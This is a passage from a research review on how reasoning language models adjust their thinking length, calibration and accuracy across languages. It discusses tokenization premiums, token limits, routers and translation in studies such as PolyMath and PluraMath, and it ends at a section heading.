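A model's likely reasoning length can be predicted from its activations before it starts reasoning. Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, using models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, most of them based on Qwen. A simple probe on the activations for a mathematics question predicted the number of reasoning tokens with a correlation above 0.8.

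They then averaged the activations for questions at each of five difficulty levels and subtracted the average for the easiest level from each of the others. The four differences pointed in almost exactly the same direction and grew with difficulty. Adding a small multiple of this direction to the activations made the marker less likely and the trace longer. Subtracting it had the opposite effect and usually lowered accuracy, while the length of the final answer hardly changed.

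Sheng and colleagues' tests are better evidence of a causal link than Lugoloobi and Russell's experiment, because they cover several reasoning models and show how the length changes. Pushing a model towards "hard" produced more text in both experiments, but the effects on accuracy differed. In Sheng and colleagues' tests, accuracy rose slightly, by up to 5.8 percentage points on one set of contest problems. The difference may come from the models, since extra text helps only if the model uses it to reason and not to repeat itself.

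Language could affect when a model stops thinking in at least two ways, though neither experiment compared languages. First, the signal that predicts reasoning length may transfer poorly between languages. Sheng and colleagues found that later layers predict length better, and in LLaMA models the difficulty signal transfers worst between languages in the later layers. Researchers could test this by fitting a length probe on English questions and applying it to Thai translations. Second, a model that saw mostly English traces in training may have learned less reliably when to produce the stopping marker in Thai. Researchers could test this by having the model reason in Thai about English questions.

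A model may also have a difficulty signal but fail to use it. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* measures how often a model's reasoning trace is at least three times the typical length for a question. Before training on Greek reasoning, the model's traces were this long on 98.0% of easy questions and 98.4% of hard ones. The probe results cast doubt on the paper's inference that this model had no representation of difficulty. The model is at least as likely to have represented difficulty and written overly long traces anyway, and with the rate on easy questions already so close to 100%, the rate on hard ones could hardly have been higher. After training, the rate on easy questions was between 0.2% and 12%.

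### Training a model to budget its tokens

Developers can also train a model to match its effort to the question. Penalising long traces tends to teach the model to be brief about everything. Lyu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Budget Policy Optimization for Adaptive Reasoning*, try to avoid this by training the model with several token budgets. For each training problem, the model writes 16 answers, split into four groups with budgets of 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 2,560 tokens. Each trace starts with a sentence stating its budget.

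A wrong answer earns nothing. A correct answer that stays within a budget of b tokens earns

R = β cos(πb / 2L),

where L is the maximum length and β sets the scale. The reward is higher for smaller budgets, so short traces pay off on easy problems. A correct answer that exceeds its budget earns less, in proportion to the excess and with a further reduction for length. On a hard problem, where short traces fail, the larger budgets earn more because only they produce correct answers.

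The method, HBPO, raised a small reasoning model's average accuracy on four mathematics tests from 56.3% to 59.4% and cut its average token use from 7,921 to 3,120. The trained model used 670 tokens per problem on grade-school arithmetic and 5,606 on a difficult contest. Lyu and colleagues also trained another small model with a plain length reward. Its traces became much shorter, but it scored only 23.3% on the contest, compared with 31.1% under HBPO.

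Lyu and colleagues did not compare languages, but the formula shows how tokenization could affect the result. In a language with a premium of 2, reasoning that needs 1,024 tokens in English needs 2,048. With β at 1 and L at 4,096, the limit used in training, correct answers earn the following rewards.

| Trace | English | Language with a premium of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 0.92 (1,024 tokens) | 0.71 (2,048 tokens) |
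| Half as much reasoning | 0.98 (512 tokens) | 0.92 (1,024 tokens) |
| Share of correct answers the shorter trace must keep to earn more | 94% | 77% |

Halving the reasoning increases the reward in English only if the model keeps at least 94% of its correct answers, but in the other language it does so even if the model loses more than a fifth of them. A model trained this way on traces in both languages would have a stronger incentive to sacrifice accuracy for shorter reasoning in the other language. The full training rule also compares answers with one another, which could weaken this effect, and a model that always reasons in English would not be affected. Developers could remove the bias by multiplying both the budgets and the maximum length by the trace language's premium.

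### Effort settings in commercial models

OpenAI's effort setting and Anthropic's adaptive thinking adjust reasoning lengths the model has already learned, so the same setting may lead to different amounts of reasoning in different languages. Researchers can check this without access to the model's internals by translating problems of known difficulty and comparing token counts at the same setting.

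When Lugoloobi and colleagues raised GPT-OSS-20B's effort setting from low to high, its accuracy on mathematics rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, and the length of its reasoning traces became more closely tied to how hard the problems are for humans. A higher setting seems to strengthen the pattern the model already has. If that pattern differs between languages, raising the effort might widen the difference, but testing this would require problems in languages other than English.

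A token limit creates a more predictable problem. OpenAI's limit covers both the trace and the visible answer, so the language of the answer affects whether it fits, even when the model reasons in English. Suppose the limit is 2,000 tokens, the English trace takes 1,200, and the answer would take 300 in English. An English speaker gets the full answer. Odia takes 5.01 times as many tokens as English on OpenAI's o200k tokenizer, so the same answer in Odia would take about 1,500 tokens. The limit would cut it off after 800, about halfway through, even though the model reasoned for equally long in both cases.

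### Routers that compare draft answers

A router is a separate procedure that decides which questions should get more computation. *DART* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes one that needs no training. The model first writes two quick draft answers without thinking. If they agree, the router accepts the answer. Otherwise, it has the model think, with a token budget based on the average entropy over all the tokens in both drafts. Entropy measures the model's uncertainty and is high when many next tokens seem about equally likely.

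When DART was tested with Qwen3-8B on 500 mathematics problems, the drafts agreed 78% of the time, and 90.8% of the answers they agreed on were correct. Agreement fell from 97.7% on the easiest problems to 59.7% on the hardest, so it tracks difficulty. DART scored 88.2% overall, compared with 85.6% when the model always thought, a difference within the margin of error. It used 67% fewer thinking tokens. Of DART's 59 errors, 36 came from drafts that agreed on a wrong answer.

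Lee and colleagues tested DART on mathematics and code without comparing languages. What it would do in a language the model knows poorly is therefore a matter of inference, and the answer depends on the kind of mistake. If the model gives answer i with probability pᵢ, two independent drafts agree with probability

P(agree) = Σpᵢ².

Suppose a router compares two draft answers and sends the question for more thinking if they disagree. If the model answers correctly 80% of the time in English and its mistakes are scattered, the drafts agree about 64% of the time. If its Swahili is weaker and it answers correctly only 50% of the time, with mistakes still scattered, the drafts agree about 25% of the time. The router then sends three quarters of the Swahili questions for more thinking, as an adaptive system should. But if the model misreads a Swahili word and gives the same wrong answer 80% of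 the time, the drafts again agree about 64% of the time. When they agree on that answer, the router accepts it without more thinking, even though these questions need it most. Catching such cases would require checking whether the model understood the question.

The budget for disagreements could also vary with language. When a tokenizer splits words into many pieces, the later pieces are often easy to predict, which lowers the average entropy and therefore the budget. Unfamiliar vocabulary would raise both. It is hard to predict which effect would be larger. Either way, the budget would still be measured in raw tokens.

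*Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (Hossen, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes a closely related experiment that did compare languages. The experiment routed multiple-choice questions in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu between a small and a larger model of the same family, with thinking switched off. The router measured the small model's confidence as the difference in probability between its two most probable answers. It pooled the questions from all four languages and sent the half with the lowest confidence to the larger model.

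The share of questions that the router sent on differed between languages, with a gap between the highest and lowest shares of 3 to 30 percentage points across nine combinations of task and model family. English had the lowest average share, at 44%, compared with 51% to 53% for the other languages. Its accuracy was much higher, at 61% compared with 48% to 52%. On average, the router gave more computation to the languages that needed it, although Bangla received the least in three of the nine combinations.

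Hossen and colleagues also tried giving each language the same share. Overall accuracy hardly changed, and the accuracy gap between languages did not consistently shrink. In one case, equal shares lowered accuracy in the worst-served language from 58.1% to 56.3%. Equal allocation did not produce equal results, much as in the invented example of languages A and B.

The more serious problem was that, on a test of knowledge and reasoning, the small models' confidence was almost useless for finding the mistakes that the larger model could correct. Even in their most confident fifth of answers, between 63% and 86% were wrong. These models had at most 1.7 billion parameters and the questions were very hard, so stronger models should do better. Still, the result shows how a router can fail to give extra computation to questions that a model gets wrong with confidence.

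### Confidence in different languages

How a router treats a language therefore depends partly on calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. The usual measure of failure is expected calibration error, which sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy:

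ECE = Σ (n_g/N) |accuracy_g − confidence_g|,

where n_g is the number of answers in group g and N is the total.

*Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured this for eight model families. On exam questions in 15 languages, LLaMA3's error was 4.6% in English and averaged 23.1% in the other languages. Qwen3's gap was much smaller, with 12.1% in English and 13.7% in the others, possibly because it was trained on 119 languages. One family, Olmo3, had slightly higher error in English.

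When a model's confidence determines how long it thinks, the direction of any error in that confidence matters as much as the size. LLaMA3 was underconfident on these questions outside English, so a router with a single confidence threshold would give it more thinking time than its accuracy warranted. Aya, a model family built for many languages, was overconfident in all of them, so the same router would give it too little.

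Whether a model is overconfident or underconfident can also change with the task. When LLaMA3 wrote out its reasoning on mathematics problems in Bengali, it got 18% right, and one measure of its confidence had a calibration error of 66%. Underconfidence could account for at most 18 points of that error, so the model must have been far too confident. A correction learned from multiple-choice questions could make calibration worse on mathematics.

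Other research mostly points to overconfidence outside English. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that when GPT-4o phrased answers with strong certainty, 11% were wrong in English and 18% in Mandarin. Training may be partly responsible. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that training models to follow instructions using data from high-resource languages can greatly increase their confidence in low-resource languages, with little or no gain in accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that commercial models are more overconfident on harder tasks. The study did not compare languages, but models might well also be more overconfident in languages that make tasks harder for them.

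Zhou and colleagues found that for most languages other than English, confidence is better calibrated in layers shortly before the last than in the last layer itself. The model therefore seems to contain some information about its own accuracy that is missing from its last layer. They trained a selector to choose a layer for each answer without being told the language. On mathematics problems, the selector halved LLaMA3's calibration error outside English, from 38.4% to 19.2%, but raised the error in English from 14.8% to 20.1%.

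A router has to tell right answers from wrong ones, and good calibration on average doesn't ensure that it can. Zhou and colleagues measured how well models' confidence separates the two, as the chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than an incorrect one, where 50% is no better than guessing. Every model family did worse outside English. LLaMA3 scored 80% in English and 64% in other languages, and even Qwen3, whose calibration error hardly differed, scored 82% and 73%. A router that relied on this confidence would more often send the wrong questions for extra thinking in those languages, even if it sent the same share as in English.

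## How long models think in different languages

Differences in how models judge difficulty, decide when to stop and rate their own confidence could make them think longer in some languages than in others. Three studies compared how long models think in different languages, using mathematics problems and school tests. None corrected trace lengths for the tokenization premium, so a longer trace may not contain more reasoning.

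### How large the differences are

*PolyMath* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 language models on 500 mathematics problems in 18 languages, from English and Chinese to Swahili and Telugu. The problems are divided into four levels of 125 each, from school word problems through exams and competitions to olympiads and research-level questions. Most models could write up to 65,536 tokens per problem, enough for very long reasoning traces.

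According to the paper's abstract, thinking length "differs significantly by language". The abstract covers all the models, and the large differences come from those that do not write a separate reasoning trace. Among reasoning models, the differences are small, according to the paper's detailed analysis.

On the hardest problems, Wang and colleagues divided each model's average thinking length in the language where it thought longest by its average in the language where it thought least. The ratios for five reasoning models were 1.21, 1.21, 1.25, 1.37 and 1.45. Three models without a reasoning stage had ratios of 2.32 (Qwen-2.5-Max), 6.30 (DeepSeek-V3) and 7.92 (Llama-3.3-70B). For these three, thinking length is the length of the working in their answers.

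Each large ratio came from one or two languages. Llama wrote far more in Korean than in any other language, Qwen wrote most in Telugu and Bengali, and DeepSeek-V3 wrote most in English and Chinese. Wang and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-V3 had begun to learn long step-by-step reasoning in English but not in other languages, while Llama and Qwen were wordy in languages they knew less well. Tokenization alone could explain the Qwen result, because the Qwen2.5 tokenizer uses about seven times as many tokens for Telugu as for English.

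Among the reasoning models, no language had the longest traces at every level, which is some evidence against a consistent bias towards one language. The differences still affect cost. At a ratio of 1.45, a trace that takes 10,000 tokens in one language takes 14,500 in another.

The PISA test produced larger differences. Sapenov and Savelka gave GPT-5.1 and two Claude models human and machine translations of its questions. They used five settings and five repetitions, for a total of 107,500 calls. GPT-5.1's output was longest in Icelandic, where it used 1.51 times as many tokens as in English. Claude used 2.01 times as many tokens in Thai as in English.

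Both studies mostly cover languages with a fair amount of training text. *PLURAMATH* (Hämmerl, Dementieva and colleagues, 2026) translated the PolyMath problems into 18 languages that developers serve less well, including Odia, Amharic, Chuvash and Lower Sorbian, which has about 7,000 native speakers. Native speakers checked the translations. The researchers then compared 27 models on these languages and on English, German, Spanish and Russian.

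The two best models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4, generated only slightly more tokens in the underrepresented languages. On the hardest problems, Claude averaged 1,047 tokens in the four high-resource languages and 1,173 in the 18 underrepresented ones, a difference of 12%. GPT-5.4 averaged 574 and 617, a difference of 7%. On the next-hardest problems, the differences were 7% for Claude and 17% for GPT-5.4.

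The token counts for GPT-5.4 probably leave out most of its thinking. Hämmerl and colleagues counted every model's text with the tokenizer from a small Qwen3 model, but OpenAI does not show customers the reasoning trace. GPT-5.4's count of a few hundred tokens for an olympiad problem is about what one would expect for a worked answer alone. Their conclusion that the best models reason more concisely is therefore doubtful for GPT-5.4.

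### What tokenization can explain

The ratios in PolyMath are small partly because many of the traces were in English whatever the language of the question. Wang and colleagues checked three of the reasoning models and found that each wrote between 63% and 69% of its traces in English, including traces for English questions. DeepSeek-R1 reasoned in English on every Telugu problem and 96% of the Thai ones. Trace lengths for these problems can be compared directly with those for English questions, so a ratio close to 1 means the model reasoned about as much in both cases.

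That argument does not apply to all 18 languages. DeepSeek-R1 wrote almost all its traces for Arabic problems in Arabic, and most of its traces for Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Russian problems in the language of the question. Wang and colleagues do not give the adjusted trace lengths needed to compare these traces with English ones.

In the PISA test, the correlation between input and output tokens across the 43 languages was 0.950 for Claude and 0.334 for GPT-5.1. Sapenov and Savelka conclude that languages that need more input tokens also tend to make Claude reason for longer. However, tokenization alone could produce a correlation this high.

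Suppose a question takes Q tokens in English and the model's reasoning takes R. Suppose also that the model does the same reasoning in every language and writes it in the language of the question. In a language with a premium of p,

input = pQ and output = pR.

The output length is always the same multiple of the input length, so the correlation between them across languages is exactly 1, even though the model reasons equally in all of them. If the model always reasoned in English, equal reasoning would produce the same output length for every input language, so any correlation would have to come from real differences in the amount of reasoning.

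Claude's behaviour lies between these two cases. Given the same Icelandic question, it reasoned in English in one run and in Icelandic in another. It also quoted passages from a Kazakh text while reasoning about them in English, which adds tokens in the question's language to a mostly English trace.

The figures for Thai show how much this matters. Claude's input took 2.71 times as many tokens in Thai as in English and its output 2.01 times as many. If the whole output was in Thai, with the same premium as the questions, its adjusted length was 2.01/2.71, or 74% of the English length. Claude would then have reasoned less in Thai, not more. If it wrote a share s of its reasoning in Thai and the rest in English, it did the same amount of reasoning in both languages when

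2.71s + (1 − s) = 2.01,

which gives s = 0.59. If Claude wrote less than 59% of its reasoning in Thai, it reasoned more about the Thai questions than about the English ones. Sapenov and Savelka do not report that share, so their token counts can't settle which is true.

The Claude figures are also harder to interpret. Reasoning cannot be turned off in Claude Opus 4.5, so the researchers used the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 for the no-reasoning setting and for a variant in which the prompt appeared twice. They also told the Claude models to write text inside reasoning tags before answering, and Haiku wrote a lot of it. With human translations, Haiku averaged about 525 tokens per answer in the no-reasoning setting, while Opus averaged about 420 at its highest setting. GPT-5.1 used 11 tokens with reasoning off.

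These two Haiku settings produced 61% of Claude's output tokens. The correlation of 0.950 probably pools all five settings. If so, it mainly describes the visible working of Haiku, a small model, and not how Opus adjusts its thinking.

Tokenization explains GPT-5.1's results less well. Greek had the highest input premium, at 1.84, but Icelandic had the longest output. If GPT-5.1 had done equal amounts of reasoning in the language of each question, Greek should have had the longest output too, or close to it. Its traces are hidden, so nobody outside OpenAI knows what language they were in. If they were in English, GPT-5.1 did about 50% more reasoning for Icelandic questions, but if they were in Icelandic, the premium might account for the difference.

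In PluraMath, the best models' outputs were nearly equal in length across languages, but the models may have reasoned less in the underrepresented ones. At the second-hardest level, the questions took 1.57 times as many tokens on average in the underrepresented languages as in the high-resource ones, while Claude's output was only 1.07 times as long. If Claude wrote entirely in the language of the question, and its output needed the same proportion of extra tokens as the questions did, it wrote about a third less in the underrepresented languages. The difference would be smaller if part of the output was in English or in formulas.

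### How the premium changes with difficulty

Hard mathematics problems have a lower premium than school word problems because they contain more formulas. Wang and colleagues found that words make up 97% of the text at the easiest level and 44% at the next. The lengths of the PluraMath questions show this effect.

| Level | English question, tokens | Odia question, tokens | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
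| Low | 60 | 471 | 7.9 |
| Medium | 96 | 346 | 3.6 |
| High | 114 | 536 | 4.7 |
| Top | 118 | 604 | 5.1 |

With the same tokenizer, the premium for easy Odia problems is more than twice the premium for medium ones. Dividing the token counts of all traces in a language by a single premium would therefore give inaccurate lengths for at least some of them.

This also weakens comparisons within one language, which otherwise avoid most of the distortion from tokenization. Suppose a model's reasoning takes the equivalent of 1,000 English tokens on an easy problem and 3,000 on a medium one. If it reasons in Odia, and its traces have the same premiums as the questions, the token count rises from about 7,900 to 10,800. That is an increase of less than 40% for three times as much reasoning, so the model would appear to respond weakly to difficulty in Odia.

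### Traces that stop early

Hämmerl and colleagues found signs that some models respond less to difficulty in underrepresented languages. Models often wrote slightly more in these languages on the easiest problems, but sometimes less on the harder ones. If the pattern is real, these models fail the standard of equal responsiveness. Hämmerl and colleagues suggest the models wrote less because they failed to reach a solution. A token limit is a simpler explanation for at least some of the models.

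The paper gives a limit of 2,000 tokens for every run. But Qwen3-235B, a large open model, averaged 3,999 tokens on the hardest problems in the high-resource languages, with a standard deviation of zero, so it must have hit a limit of about 4,000 every time. In the underrepresented languages, it averaged 3,331 tokens, with a standard deviation of only 19.

An average between 2,000 and 4,000 tokens with so little variation is odd, unless the limit differed between languages. A limit of 4,000 in twelve of the 18 languages and 2,000 in the other six would give an average of 3,333. Two other Qwen models show almost the same drop, from 3,920 to 3,272 and from 3,919 to 3,276. Kimi-K2.5, whose traces stopped near 2,000 tokens in both groups, shows no drop. The paper doesn't mention different limits, so this is an inference from the averages. If it is correct, the shorter traces had nothing to do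 with how the models reason.

The limit also had a large effect on accuracy. With medium effort, Qwen3-235B solved 92.8% of the easiest problems in English, 3.2% of those at the next level and none at the two hardest levels. In the PolyMath experiment, which had a limit of 65,536 tokens, a version of the same model solved about 40% of the hardest problems.

Native speakers read some of the PluraMath traces, covering 12 problems per level in each language, and recorded whether the reasoning had finished. In each table cell, the first figure is for Russian and the second is for ten underrepresented languages.

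| Model | Low | Medium | High | Top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 100%, 91% | 75%, 71% | 67%, 61% | 67%, 70% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 100%, 95% | 8%, 55% | 17%, 46% | 0%, 28% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 67%, 71% | 25%, 49% | 8%, 53% | 8%, 49% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100%, 100% | 75%, 67% | 67%, 47% | 33%, 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100%, 88% | 25%, 22% | 8%, 6% | 0%, 1% |

Each Russian figure is based on only 12 traces, so one trace changes it by about eight percentage points. Even so, the table shows that a short trace can mean several things.

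The length limit cut off nearly all of DeepSeek-V3.2's traces on the hardest problems, so their average lengths were almost the same: 2,119 tokens in the high-resource languages and 2,113 in the others. These lengths don't show whether the model would have reasoned for longer in one language than in another without the limit.

Ministral-3-8B shows a different pattern. It finished none of the hardest problems in Russian but 28% of them in the underrepresented languages. But the annotators rated its Russian reasoning as sound and step-by-step in every case, while the score for the underrepresented languages was 55%. Its accuracy at this level was about 1% in both groups of languages. The model seems to have stopped reasoning sooner in the languages it was weaker in, or at least to have given answers with less support.

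A short trace can also be efficient. The clearest evidence is the Greek experiment described earlier, in which a model trained to reason in Greek wrote far shorter traces and was just as accurate. The experiment does not show that Greek itself is efficient, because the training could also have taught the model to be brief.

Long reasoning traces may contain a lot of waste. In one easy problem, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raise its value by 150%. When asked in Ukrainian for his profit, DeepSeek-V3.2 worked out the correct answer of $70,000. It then kept revisiting other readings of the question, such as whether the increase applied to the cost of the repairs, until it ran out of tokens without giving a final answer. When the model gave no final answer to an easy problem in an underrepresented language, its reasoning contained the correct answer 62% of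 the time.

Interpreting a short reasoning trace requires knowing whether the model stopped by itself and whether its answer was right. A model that stopped by itself reasoned efficiently if its answer was right, but may have given up if it was wrong. If the model hit the length limit, the trace's length mostly reflects that limit.

### Trace length and accuracy

The reasoning models in PolyMath came fairly close to the equal-tokens standard in mathematics but fell well short of equal accuracy across languages. On the hardest problems, no model's average trace in the language with the longest traces was more than 1.45 times as long as in the language with the shortest. QwQ-32B, one of these models, scored 52.5 in English and 36.8 in Telugu on a scale of 0 to 100 that gives more weight to harder problems.

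Wang and colleagues also compared average length with accuracy across the 18 languages. On the easiest problems, models tended to be less accurate in languages where they wrote more. At the harder levels, length and accuracy had little relationship for most reasoning models, but DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B were more accurate in languages where they wrote more.

These results do not show that extra thinking helped those two models. Both also tended to be less accurate in languages where they reasoned in the language of the question, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.75 at the two hardest levels. Perhaps their English traces were both longer and better, in which case length would correlate with accuracy without causing it.

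In the PISA test, languages that cost more tended to have lower accuracy, with a correlation of −0.484 for Claude and −0.339 for GPT-5.1. Sapenov and Savelka take this as a sign that models reason longer and less effectively in some languages. But cost also includes the tokens in the question, which depend on the tokenizer and not on how long the model thinks. Claude's input was nearly three times as large as its output. Languages with little training text tend to have high token premiums and low accuracy, so higher cost could accompany lower accuracy even if the model thought for equally long in every language.

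Another problem is that there were only 25 questions, so a model that always gets one wrong in a particular language loses four percentage points there. Claude's accuracy gap between Thai and English was 5.1 points, and GPT-5.1's gap between Greek and German was 5.3, each equivalent to little more than one question. At the highest reasoning setting, Greek had the lowest accuracy for Claude and the joint lowest for GPT-5.1. Both models may be weak in Greek, but one confusing sentence in a Greek translation could have a similar effect.

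Trace lengths depend on even fewer questions, since the nine hardest account for nearly four fifths of GPT-5.1's output tokens. GPT-5.1 also used 8% fewer output tokens on machine translations than on the official human ones, with slightly higher accuracy, so a difference of that size between two languages may come from the translations.

PolyMath has 20 times as many questions, which makes its averages more reliable, but translation errors remain a risk. Experts found and corrected content errors in up to 20% of the harder Swahili and Thai problems. Hämmerl and colleagues later found more translation errors in the published version, and some wrong answers in the English data.

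### The measurements compared

The PolyMath comparison is the best evidence on reasoning models because it has many questions and a generous token limit. It suggests that the raw length of reasoning traces differs modestly between languages, at least in mathematics, where many traces were in English. However, its models are from early 2025. The newest models in the three studies include GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and Anthropic has since moved to a fifth generation of Claude models, so the exact ratios may not hold for the models people use now.

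| Study | Unit | Tokenization controlled? | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, reasoning models | Tokens | No, but many traces were in English | Longest language 1.21 to 1.45 times the shortest on the hardest problems |
| Wang and colleagues, three models without a reasoning stage | Tokens in the worked answer | No | Longest language 2.32 to 7.92 times the shortest |
| Sapenov and Savelka, GPT-5.1 | Output tokens | No, and the trace language is unknown | Up to 1.51 times English, in Icelandic |
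| Sapenov and Savelka, Claude | Output tokens, mostly from Haiku | No, and the trace language varied | 2.01 times English in Thai, which may reflect the premium |
| Hämmerl and colleagues | Tokens from a single tokenizer | Between models, but not between languages | Two best models 7% to 17% longer in underrepresented languages at the two hardest levels; token limits obscure many other results |
| *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* | Words | Yes, although words differ between languages | Median fell from 1,010 to 150 after training to reason in Greek, with equal accuracy |

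## Which language models reason in, and why accuracy differs

Many models reason in English even when the question is in another language, so a gap in accuracy between languages can have two causes. The model may misunderstand the question, or it may understand it but reason poorly in a language other than English. Researchers have found strong evidence for both, largely because they had their models reason in different languages.

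### The preference for English

In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six open reasoning models 370 mathematics and science questions in 11 languages and told them which language to reason in. One of the largest, a DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters, reasoned in the requested language on 94% of grade-school problems but on only 46% of problems from the AIME, a difficult American contest. When told to reason in French about contest problems written in French, it used English about 97% of the time, and when given the same task in Japanese, it mostly used Chinese. English and Chinese are the most common languages in the model's training data.

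Reinforcement learning may strengthen the preference for English. According to research cited in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (Kang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), training that rewards only correct answers encourages models to go back to English.

Researchers can override the preference by writing the first words of the trace themselves. Qi and colleagues inserted a sentence in the required language saying that the model would now think in that language. The model then tends to continue in that language, and the 32B model's compliance with the language requirement on contest problems rose from 46% to 98%. Most of the experiments below that control the trace language use a similar opening.

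### Misunderstanding the question

Kang and colleagues let their models reason in English, as they usually do, and asked where accuracy was lost. They divided the work into understanding the question, reasoning about it and writing the answer. The gap for a language is the model's best accuracy in any language minus its accuracy in that one. They then made two changes, separately and together:

1. They started the trace with a correct English translation of the question, phrased as the model's own understanding of it.
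2. They took the answer from the trace instead of the final reply, so that mistakes in writing the reply no longer counted.

The two changes may overlap, so the contribution of understanding is the average of what the translation adds without the second change and with it:

φ_U = ½[(S_U − S_0) + (S_UT − S_T)],

where S_0 is the original accuracy, S_U and S_T are the accuracies with the first and second change, and S_UT is the accuracy with both. A matching formula gives the contribution of writing the answer. Kang and colleagues attribute the rest of the gap to reasoning.

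On the easiest PolyMath problems, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, scored 96.5% in English and 29.3% in Swahili, a gap of 67.2 points. The translation alone raised the Swahili score to 88.0%, the second change alone raised it to 31.7%, and both together raised it to 90.1%. By the formula, understanding accounts for about 59 points of the gap, writing the answer for about 2 and reasoning for about 6.

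Understanding matters less in high-resource languages. For German, the same calculation attributes only about 2 of 8.5 points to understanding. It attributes the rest to reasoning, but that remainder also includes anything else that lowers accuracy, such as errors in the German versions of the problems.

Qwen3-4B's Swahili scores are another sign that the language was the obstacle. The model scored 45.6% on the medium problems, higher than on the easiest ones, although in English its accuracy fell from 96.5% on the easiest problems to 74.7% on the medium ones. The medium problems contain far more formulas, which a model can read without knowing Swahili. Across ten languages and five models, Kang and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.95 between how well a model translates a language into English and how well it solves problems in that language.

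### Detecting and translating misunderstood questions

If a system could tell which questions a model had misunderstood, it could translate only those. Kang and colleagues count a question as misunderstood if the model gets it wrong without a translation and right with one. They leave out questions the model gets wrong both times. This method will mislabel some of the remaining questions, because a model can also get a question right on a second attempt by luck.

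The best detector of misunderstanding for Qwen3-4B was a small neural network that takes the model's activation at the end of the trace as input, much like a difficulty probe. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on misunderstood and understood questions, was 85.5% on the easiest PolyMath problems. GPT-4.1-mini reached 71.7% by reading the trace, and guessing from the language alone gave 66.2%. Asking the model whether it had understood gave only 61.6%. The activations therefore contain information about misunderstanding that is missing from the model's self-reports. On gpt-oss-20b, the detector reached only 75.4%.

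In the resulting method, Selective Translation, the model reasons about the question as usual. If the detector finds a misunderstanding, the model starts again with an English translation at the beginning of its trace. The table gives Qwen3-4B's accuracy.

| Questions | No translation | Selective Translation | All translated | Share that Selective Translation translates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, ten languages | 81.1% | 88.0% | 89.4% | 19.3% |
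| Mathematics, Swahili | 29.3% | 81.3% | 85.3% | 86.4% |
| Mathematics, Telugu | 69.9% | 77.1% | 80.5% | 37.9% |
| Mathematics, English | 96.5% | 96.3% | 96.0% | 1.6% |
| Science and mathematics exams, ten languages | 72.7% | 74.3% | 76.5% | 20.8% |

On the mathematics problems, translating about a fifth of the questions achieved 83% of the gain from translating them all. On the exam questions it achieved only 42%, so the method works less well there than Kang and colleagues suggest. The share translated is an average across languages, and the method translated most of the Swahili questions but almost none of the English ones. The translations came from GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, so part of the improvement is due to GPT-4.1's abilities.

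Selective Translation also adds waiting time, because the model has to produce one trace for the detector to examine and a second if it misunderstood the question. Swahili speakers would wait for two traces far more often than English speakers. The detector worked about as well on only the first 4,096 tokens of a trace, which would limit the delay.

### Reasoning in the language of the question

Kang and colleagues let their models reason in English, so they could not measure how well the models reason in Swahili. In *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages*, Barua, Eisape and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek models of up to 32B parameters on 60 AIME problems in nine languages other than English, and had the models reason either in English or in the language of the question.

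When models reasoned in English about questions in other languages, larger models were more accurate. On Chinese and French questions, models of every size matched their accuracy on English questions. On Japanese, Afrikaans, Thai and Latvian questions, the larger models came within about ten points of that accuracy. On Marathi, Telugu and Swahili questions, accuracy was still much lower than on English questions even at 32B, which fits the explanation that models misunderstand questions in low-resource languages.

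Reasoning in the language of the question lowered the 32B model's accuracy by 28.8 points on average, and the model did no better in any language than a 7B model working entirely in English. Accuracy in Marathi, Telugu and Swahili was near zero at every model size.

Part of that loss may come from a limit of 32,768 tokens per response, which was the same in every language. The table gives the 32B model's average response length, in thousands of tokens, for seven of the ten languages tested.

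| Question language | Contest, English trace | Contest, same-language trace | Exam questions, English trace | Exam questions, same-language trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 12.1 | 12.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| French | 11.0 | 7.7 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| Chinese | 11.0 | 15.7 | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| Thai | 11.1 | 18.9 | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| Swahili | 11.7 | 23.0 | 3.4 | 8.5 |
| Marathi | 11.1 | 28.3 | 2.9 | 17.3 |
| Telugu | 10.7 | 31.1 | 3.0 | 26.7 |

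The Telugu contest responses averaged 31,100 tokens, so most of them must have reached the token limit or come close to it. Qwen2.5, on which the model is based, uses about 7 times as many tokens for Telugu as for the same text in English. At that ratio, the limit allows only as much reasoning as about 4,700 tokens of English, but the model used 12,100 on average in English. Formulas lower the ratio, but even if they halved it, the average English trace would not fit within the limit when written in Telugu. The near-zero accuracy in Telugu therefore doesn't show that the model cannot reason in the language.

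The token limit cannot explain the French result, because the French traces averaged 7,700 tokens, far below the limit. They were also 30% shorter than the English traces for the same French questions, and the difference would be larger after adjusting for the extra tokens French needs to express the same content. This is fairly clear evidence that the language of the trace affects how much a model reasons.

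On the exam questions, the 32B model was more accurate when reasoning in French or Chinese than in English, despite the shorter French traces. Barua and colleagues suggest that models can reason well in these languages over a short trace but not over a long one. The exam questions may also depend more on knowledge, which would make the quality of the reasoning less important.

### Traces that lose the thread

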